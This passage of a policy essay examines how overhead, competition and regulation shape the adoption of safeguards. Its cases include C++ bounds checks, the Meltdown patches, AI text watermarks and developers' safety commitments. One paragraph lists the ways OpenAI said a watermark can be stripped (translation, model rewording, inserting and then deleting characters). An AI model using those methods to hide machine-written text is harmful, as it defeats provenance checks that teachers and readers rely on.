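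Google's checks add less overhead than SoftBound mostly because they check less. Google turned on checks in the standard C++ library, which supplies common data structures such as lists that can grow. When a program tries to access item 12 of a ten-item list, the library now stops it. The library doesn't check code that uses raw pointers, so C++ remains unsafe in ways SoftBound would have prevented. Google is converting that code separately.

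The compiler also removes checks it can prove unnecessary, such as a check on each item in a loop that already stops at the end of the list. Google's engineers found one needless check in the library itself, and removing it cut the overhead from 0.35% to 0.30%. They let a handful of speed-critical pieces of code skip the checks after a safety review, and a very small number of components did not use the checks at all.

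Even a 0.30% overhead is expensive for a company of Google's size. In a hypothetical fleet of a million servers, it would use the full capacity of 3,000. Google describes the computing resources required as a "substantial commitment". The engineering also took time. Chrome adopted the checks in 2022. For its servers, Google first turned the checks on in tests and trial environments, then extended them to production over several months so that a newly exposed bug would not cause an outage.

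In return, the checks uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, some over a decade old, and Google expects them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 a year. Fixing the bugs reduced one common type of crash by 30%. The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google's own security staff tried to break in. Google therefore got a more reliable product as well as protection for its users. *Hardening the C++ Standard Library at massive scale* (Dionne, Rebert and colleagues, 2025) notes that memory errors in general are notoriously expensive to debug even when nobody attacks. Google might not have accepted the same 0.30% overhead for a safeguard that only protected outsiders.

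### Why everyone patched Meltdown

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in most of the recent processors from Intel, IBM and Apple. It let an ordinary program read kernel memory, which belongs to the core of the operating system and can hold passwords and other programs' data.

Operating systems had kept the kernel in every program's map of memory and relied on the processor to deny access. Affected processors began to use the forbidden data before they finished checking permission, and an attacker could recover it from the traces this left. The patches removed almost all of the kernel from the map used while a program runs. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to read a file. The processor must now switch maps for each call, and it may lose its store of recently used addresses, so programs that make many system calls slow down most.

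Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer at Netflix, gave these figures in *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions* (2018) and called the slowdowns the largest he had seen from a change to the Linux kernel.

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Netflix's cloud systems, expected before tuning | 0.1% to 6% |
| Netflix's cloud systems, expected after tuning | Under 2% |
| MySQL database test, 8 processors | 5% |
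| The same test, 64 processors | 3% |
| Stress test of an application with very frequent system calls | 25% |
| Artificial worst case | Over 800% |

Linux, Windows and macOS all adopted the Meltdown patches anyway. reverse.put.as' *Measuring OS X Meltdown patches performance* (2018) notes that Apple had released its patches by January 5 and reported no measurable slowdown in public benchmarks, but the post warns that security might have to wait if the slowdown threatened a whole business.

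The history of the patch lets us separate its benefit from its overhead. Researchers had proposed the same design, called KAISER, before Meltdown was disclosed. According to Corbet (2018), it was originally meant for a lesser threat, attacks that reveal where the kernel is in memory. In November 2017, still before the disclosure, a developer's estimate of a typical 5% slowdown was circulating. In a comment on *KAISER*, sorokin (2017), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, thought 5% was too much and added that small slowdowns accumulate over time. This is only one person's opinion, but the objection was reasonable for a defence against a minor threat. Within two months the design had become essential because its benefit had grown much larger, not because its overhead had fallen.

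Meltdown was unusually urgent because it affected so many computers and an attacker only had to run a program on a computer to exploit it. Cloud companies were especially exposed because they run many customers' programs on the same machines. Replacing all the faulty processors would have taken years, while a software update could reach users in days. Few AI safeguards have had a benefit as clear and immediate as that update.

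Engineers reduced much of the overhead after they had committed to the patches. *Kernel Isolation* (Gruss, Hansen and Gregg, 2018) reports a slowdown of about 2.6% at the system-call rate of Netflix's busiest database services. A processor feature that keeps stored addresses when the memory map changes lowered this to 1.1%. Handling memory in larger blocks made the test run faster than it had before the patch. Microsoft further reduced the overhead on Windows by letting highly privileged programs run without the separation.

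The Meltdown patches aren't a clear exception to the 10% rule, because they slowed most real workloads by less than that. But whether a defense stays under 10% depends on the benchmark. Szekeres and colleagues recommend testing with programs that keep the processor busy and rarely call the kernel. The Meltdown patches hardly slow such programs, although one of Gregg's applications lost a quarter of its speed.

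### How a text watermark works

Watermarks for AI-generated text have very low overhead, but companies have disagreed about whether to use them. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that software can detect but readers can't see. It could help a teacher identify an essay written by a chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's version, SynthID-Text, which chooses words by holding a small tournament.

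Suppose a model is equally likely to write "big" or "large" next. The software combines a secret key with the previous four tokens to give each word a score of 0 or 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. It then draws two candidates from the model's probabilities and keeps the higher-scoring one, breaking ties at random. If "large" scores 1 and "big" scores 0, "large" is chosen unless both draws are "big", so its probability rises from 50% to 75%. After a different four tokens the scores may be reversed, so in the long run the model still uses each word half the time.

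A detector with the key recalculates the scores and averages them over the whole text. In text without the watermark, the average should be close to 0.5. If every choice were like the one between "big" and "large", the average in watermarked text would be 0.625. Chance alone would rarely move the average by more than 0.07 over 200 tokens, so the detector could identify the watermark, but chance could easily move it by 0.2 over 20 tokens, which would make detection unreliable.

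SynthID-Text normally uses 30 rounds of this tournament, with new scores in each, to get more evidence from every word. But the scores have no effect when only one word can plausibly come next, as in the answer to a factual question. More advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer words, and RLHF can concentrate it further, which weakens the watermark.

### Google released its watermark and OpenAI held its back

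In Dathathri and colleagues' test on a model with 7 billion parameters, the watermark increased the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%. The extra work doesn't grow with the model, so the percentage should be smaller for a larger one. Low overhead was a condition of deployment for Google. Pushmeet Kohli, one of the researchers, told Axios (*Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024) that a sophisticated method is no use if a company can't run it at the scale of modern AI.

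Google also had to make the watermark compatible with a common way of speeding up models, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them. Its researchers developed one version that keeps the full speed but may make the watermark harder to detect, and another that keeps the watermark as easy to detect but may slow the model.

Google tested whether users would notice a watermark by sending some requests to a watermarked version of its Gemini chatbot and an equal number to an ordinary one. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked version and were small enough to be chance. Most users probably never rate an answer, so this test could miss subtle changes. But in a separate study, people who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side also showed no significant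 preference. Google then added the watermark to Gemini.

OpenAI had a watermark for ChatGPT too, but had not released it when the Wall Street Journal reported on it in August 2024. According to *OpenAI ChatGPT text watermark cheat detection tool*, a news report on the Journal's findings, internal documents described the watermark as 99.9% effective, and OpenAI had found that it did not reduce the quality of ChatGPT's writing. In a survey that OpenAI commissioned, people worldwide supported the idea of a detection tool by four to one.

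OpenAI responded by updating an earlier post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It said that the watermark survives light paraphrasing, but that anyone can remove it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every word and then deleting the characters. It worried that the watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. It also said that even a low error rate produces many false alarms when a detector checks a large amount of text. For instance, a detector that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 human-written essays would produce 5,000 false accusations in a school system that checked 5 million of them a year. OpenAI said it was still considering the watermark, but had given priority to images, video and sound, which it considered riskier.

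None of these reasons concerns computation. OpenAI has not published its watermark's overhead, but it is probably low, because two other methods that Google tested added less than 0.3%.

Some research supports the concern about non-native speakers. In *Silent Discrimination*, Xie analysed 1,500 essays from an English-language exam, with three levels of AI assistance, and argues that watermarks could disproportionately affect international students. A watermark would correctly reveal that these students had used AI, and a teacher might then treat legitimate help with grammar as cheating. This problem differs from the known fault of detectors that judge text by its style, which can mistake the students' own writing for a machine's.

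Google accepted some of the same weaknesses. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing weakens SynthID-Text and that it can't identify text from companies that don't use it. Two companies with similar technology and similarly low overhead made opposite decisions, so overhead can't explain the difference. One likely factor is that a watermark mainly helps teachers and readers, while the chatbot's users risk being exposed. The four-to-one survey result doesn't settle this, because people may want to check other people's writing without wanting a mark on their own.

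### The EU's duty to mark AI output

The European Union has since required companies that provide generative AI to mark text, images, video and sound in a way that software can read and detect, under Article 50(2) of its AI Act. This marking is separate from labelling, which DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means* (2026) defines as a visible notice to people.

The duty took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until December 2, 2026. The stated purpose of the four extra months was to let providers adapt without disrupting the market. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, companies that break the transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

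The law doesn't specifically require a watermark like SynthID-Text. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to compliance, offers several methods. The law firm PLMJ lists digitally signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks, with records of past output as a supplement. Metadata is information attached to a file, so it suits images better than text, which people often copy out of a chat window. Very short texts are hard to mark with any method, and the first draft of the code, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), noted that marking them would reduce their quality.

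OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft are among the code's 190 signatories, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Massin's (2026) *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* also names OpenAI as a partner in Google's work on SynthID, which covers images and other media as well as text. Neither fact shows that ChatGPT's text now carries a watermark. Existing systems had until December 2026 to comply, so it is too early to judge compliance. If OpenAI starts to watermark text, the law will be a more likely reason than any change in overhead, which was already low in 2024.

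### What a threshold can and can't predict

High overhead predicts rejection much better than low overhead predicts adoption. A safeguard that slows every user's program by 60% is very unlikely to become standard unless it prevents something as serious as Meltdown. One that adds only 0.5% may still go unused if it breaks existing software, embarrasses the people who use it or fails against a determined attacker. The exact threshold matters less than whether the developer has a strong reason to accept any overhead.

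The figures for successful techniques also exaggerate the effect of low overhead, because engineers usually optimise what they already intend to deploy. Google removed the needless check from its C++ library while it was rolling the library out, and the best measurements of the Meltdown patches came after their release. Anthropic deployed its first safety classifiers before it reduced their overhead. No company had engineers spend years speeding up SoftBound. Some of the difference in overhead between successful and failed techniques therefore results from adoption.

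The record is also incomplete, because failed techniques are documented less often. Researchers publish slow defences whether or not anyone uses them, so high-overhead failures are fairly easy to find. A company that builds a low-overhead safeguard and then shelves it has little reason to disclose it. OpenAI confirmed its text watermark only after the Journal's report, as The Decoder (2024) notes, and Chrome's removal of differential privacy became known because the code was public. If more low-overhead safeguards have failed unnoticed, low overhead is an even weaker predictor of adoption than the known cases suggest.

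## How competition and regulation change what developers will pay

Developers differ in how much overhead they will accept. A company with high profit margins can absorb the expense, and one that is well ahead of its rivals can raise prices without losing many customers. Large companies can also spread the cost of engineering over more users. But what a company will pay also depends on what its rivals do, and two companies may both reject a safeguard even though both would be better off if they both adopted it.

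### A game between two developers

Suppose two companies sell similar chatbots, and a safeguard would cost each company $12 million a year. Each company benefits by $8 million a year for every chatbot that has the safeguard, because a disaster caused by either chatbot would scare customers away from both. A company that adopts the safeguard alone has to raise its prices and loses $6 million of business to its rival. The table shows what a company gains or loses compared with neither company adopting the safeguard.

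| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Company adopts | +$4 million | −$10 million |
| Company does not adopt | +$14 million | 0 |

If both companies adopt the safeguard, each spends $12 million and gets $16 million in benefits. But each company is $10 million better off without the safeguard whatever its rival does, so neither adopts it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI companies that say they can't slow down alone.

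Reducing overhead solves the problem only if the reduction is large enough. Suppose the business lost to the rival is always worth half the safeguard's cost. If engineers cut that cost from $12 million to $6 million, each company is still $1 million better off without the safeguard. If they cut it to $4 million, each is $2 million better off with the safeguard, so both adopt it.

Liability makes it more expensive to go without the safeguard. Suppose each unprotected chatbot does $24 million of harm to outsiders a year, and a law makes the two companies split the compensation equally. Adopting the safeguard then saves a company $12 million in compensation, more than the $10 million it would otherwise lose by adopting, so both adopt. The saving would double to $24 million if each company had to pay for all the harm its own chatbot did.

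A rule requiring both companies to adopt the safeguard leaves each $4 million better off, provided the penalty for cheating is more than $10 million. With these numbers, a company would pay up to about $5.3 million for the safeguard if it had a rival, and up to $8 million if it didn't. Under the rule, each company would still benefit if the safeguard cost up to $16 million.

### Models of a race

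*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme case, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

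Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table applies the model's formulas to a few cases.

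| Teams | μ | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows the teams' capabilities | Risk if everybody knows them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity between them increase the risk in these cases. A larger μ makes capability matter more to the result, which reduces the risk because a team gains less by cutting safety. A larger μ resembles a lower alignment tax, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches that offer little reward for taking risks. The risk increases when teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts its safety to stay ahead.

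These results depend on the strong assumptions that the race happens once, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that there are no customers, courts or regulators. A company that sells a chatbot every year and would lose customers after an accident has more reason to be careful. The result about information is also fragile. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite later work in which revealing capabilities usually reduces the risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

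Jensen and colleagues ask how the price of computing power affects safety. In their model, each developer divides its computing power between performance p and safety s:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power a developer uses for performance and safety, and A, B, α and β determine how productive that computing power is. The developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are s, and its chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The alignment tax, θ, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

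When the developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 2, a developer that doubles its spending on both performance and safety multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by 0.71, so cheaper computing power makes the outcome less safe. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling multiplies the odds by 1.19. The evidence on the real value of θ is mixed. Anthropic's larger models lost less capability to alignment training than its smaller ones, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its less capable predecessor.

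In this model, a very large subsidy to one developer can make a disaster almost impossible, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, even if it goes to the developer that fears one most, because the other developer may spend less on safety to keep up. The result for large subsidies assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If a better AI system earned more even without rivals, the subsidized developer would have a reason to keep spending on performance. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them.

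### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. A new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike was to do most of this work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never got close to that share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. It disbanded the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team received about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

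The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or a small amount at first with most of it at the end. OpenAI had also said that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted their computing power toward the promise. Even under a generous reading, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's capacity as the company grew. If that capacity had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 level would have been 2.5% of the total three years later.

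The outcome fits the two-company game, since OpenAI could use the same chips for products and had no agreement that rivals would make a similar sacrifice. But Kahn's sources also describe an internal cause. Sutskever had voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and after Altman returned the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share. One source said the shortage had started before then.

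### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company removed this promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which the least careful developers would set the pace if one careful developer stopped while others continued. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

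Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do. Its announcement says it had been able to introduce these "at reasonable costs" (Anthropic, 2026), and by then its engineers had a classifier design that added only about 1% to computation. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause. A pause could cost far more than these protections, and nobody could predict how much.

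The February policy still makes some conditional promises. Anthropic would delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, or strong evidence that every close competitor had strong safeguards and Anthropic's were weaker. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but only if it can do so at a similar or lower cost. Promises like these can help companies escape a prisoner's dilemma if each can see what the others are doing. But Anthropic judges whether the evidence is strong enough.

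Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a danger threshold, saw little support in Washington for safety rules, and thought some of the strongest security measures might be impossible without government help. It also acknowledged that no rival had yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will rely on its own judgement that a model's benefits exceed its risks. He still thinks dropping the promise openly is more honest than silently breaking it later. His criticism matters for competition because rivals have little reason to match a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome.

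### Whether competitors may agree on safety

In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months, and none did. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to each company's doubt that the others would follow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a different explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which is that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

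By 2026 Amodei wanted AI development to slow down. In July, he and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing it if necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He did not promise to limit the pace of progress alone. He said that limiting it would take coordination between companies and, for some measures, government support. Outside evaluation costs less than a slowdown, and the evaluators could later check whether companies were keeping an agreement to slow down.

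The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI responded favourably on the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, notes that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Slowing down alone costs a company $10 million in the two-company game.

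Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Courts could treat a joint pause by developers as an agreement to limit output. They may also reject safety as a defence. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act does not allow this kind of argument.

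A pause works better if companies commit to it in writing, check on one another and punish defectors, but each of these steps also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Felstead thinks companies would face less legal risk, though still some, if each signed a separate contract with the same auditor. Even a small risk can deter companies from agreeing to a pause. In the two-company game, a voluntary agreement would gain each company $4 million a year, but a 10% chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit would outweigh that gain. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can collect three times their losses.

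The companies disagree about how much the law restricts them. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, but Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, the Justice Department's antitrust chief said he was open to "creative solutions" but would still take action against unlawful collaboration.

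An agreement to run a particular safety classifier would limit output much less than a pause, so a court would probably weigh its benefits. Companies may still avoid such an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny can deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. A law that required every developer to stop at a set threshold would largely remove the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

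### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and places extra duties on its developer (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). The developer must assess and reduce those risks, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models offers a way to comply. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it.

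California's law is mostly about disclosure, because the developer writes the framework it must follow. The EU rules go further by requiring developers to reduce the risk, but leave them a lot of freedom to decide how. Neither requires a particular technique, such as a safety classifier, or sets a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

A disclosure requirement alone gives a developer very little reason to adopt an expensive safeguard, because the company has to write the report either way. Publication can still help if customers or courts punish weak safeguards, or if rivals need evidence that a company is keeping an agreement. But a law that holds companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through separate documents and describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as nonbinding.

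The EU's duty to reduce risk could change developers' decisions more, because it also binds rivals that sell in Europe. Its effect depends on how much risk reduction the regulator demands. Ansari points out that the training threshold doesn't count computation used for inference, so a developer could stay under it by training a smaller model and letting it do more computation per answer. This workaround might have a benefit, since OpenAI found that small models that reason at length in writing are easier to monitor.

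In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a US law with compulsory testing, outside evaluators and limits on the speed of AI progress. Such a law would be closer to the common rule in the two-company game. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, objects that safety requirements can keep competitors out of the market. The objection has some force because much of the cost of compliance is fixed, which favours large companies. A law can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as California's does for its main requirements.

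### Whether safety pays for itself

Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety through what he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. If customers in the two-company game preferred the safer chatbot, and a company adopting the safeguard alone gained $6 million of business instead of losing it, each company would be $2 million better off with the safeguard whatever its rival did.

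There is some evidence that competition can encourage safety measures. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own, and that some companies have since added classifiers for biological weapons. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue, but customers may simply have preferred its models, so this is weak evidence that safety is commercially valuable. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, which suggests that safety doesn't always pay for itself.

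Developers can probably recover more of a safeguard's cost through customers' trust when it protects the customers themselves than when it mainly protects outsiders. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they weren't safe. An unsafe car may hurt its buyer. Customers also preferred InstructGPT to the untuned GPT-3 because alignment training made it more useful to them. But a filter that stops somebody else from making a weapon does little for the ordinary user, who notices it only when it blocks a harmless question.

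### Mandates that fix a technique

A law that prescribes a technique can force developers to keep using it after a better one appears. If a regulator had required Anthropic's original pair of classifiers in early 2025, the law would have prevented the company from switching to the system it had by January 2026, which needed about a thirtieth of the computation and was no easier to break. A ban on a technique can do similar damage, as the order against adding noise to US government statistics may do for small places.

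In its first policy, Anthropic told staff to use 1% of a model's computation to draw out its abilities in safety tests, but it later replaced such details with general requirements because specific methods can become outdated. In 2026 it called fixed lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid" and recommended that developers instead make a strong argument that the risk is low. It acknowledged that companies may disagree about what counts as good risk management. A vague standard lets each company choose the least expensive interpretation, which brings back the competitive pressure that a common rule is supposed to remove.

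A regulator could instead set a required result, such as a maximum success rate for independent attackers, and let developers find the least expensive way to meet it. Developers would then have a reason to reduce overhead without weakening the protection. But the result is hard to measure. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.
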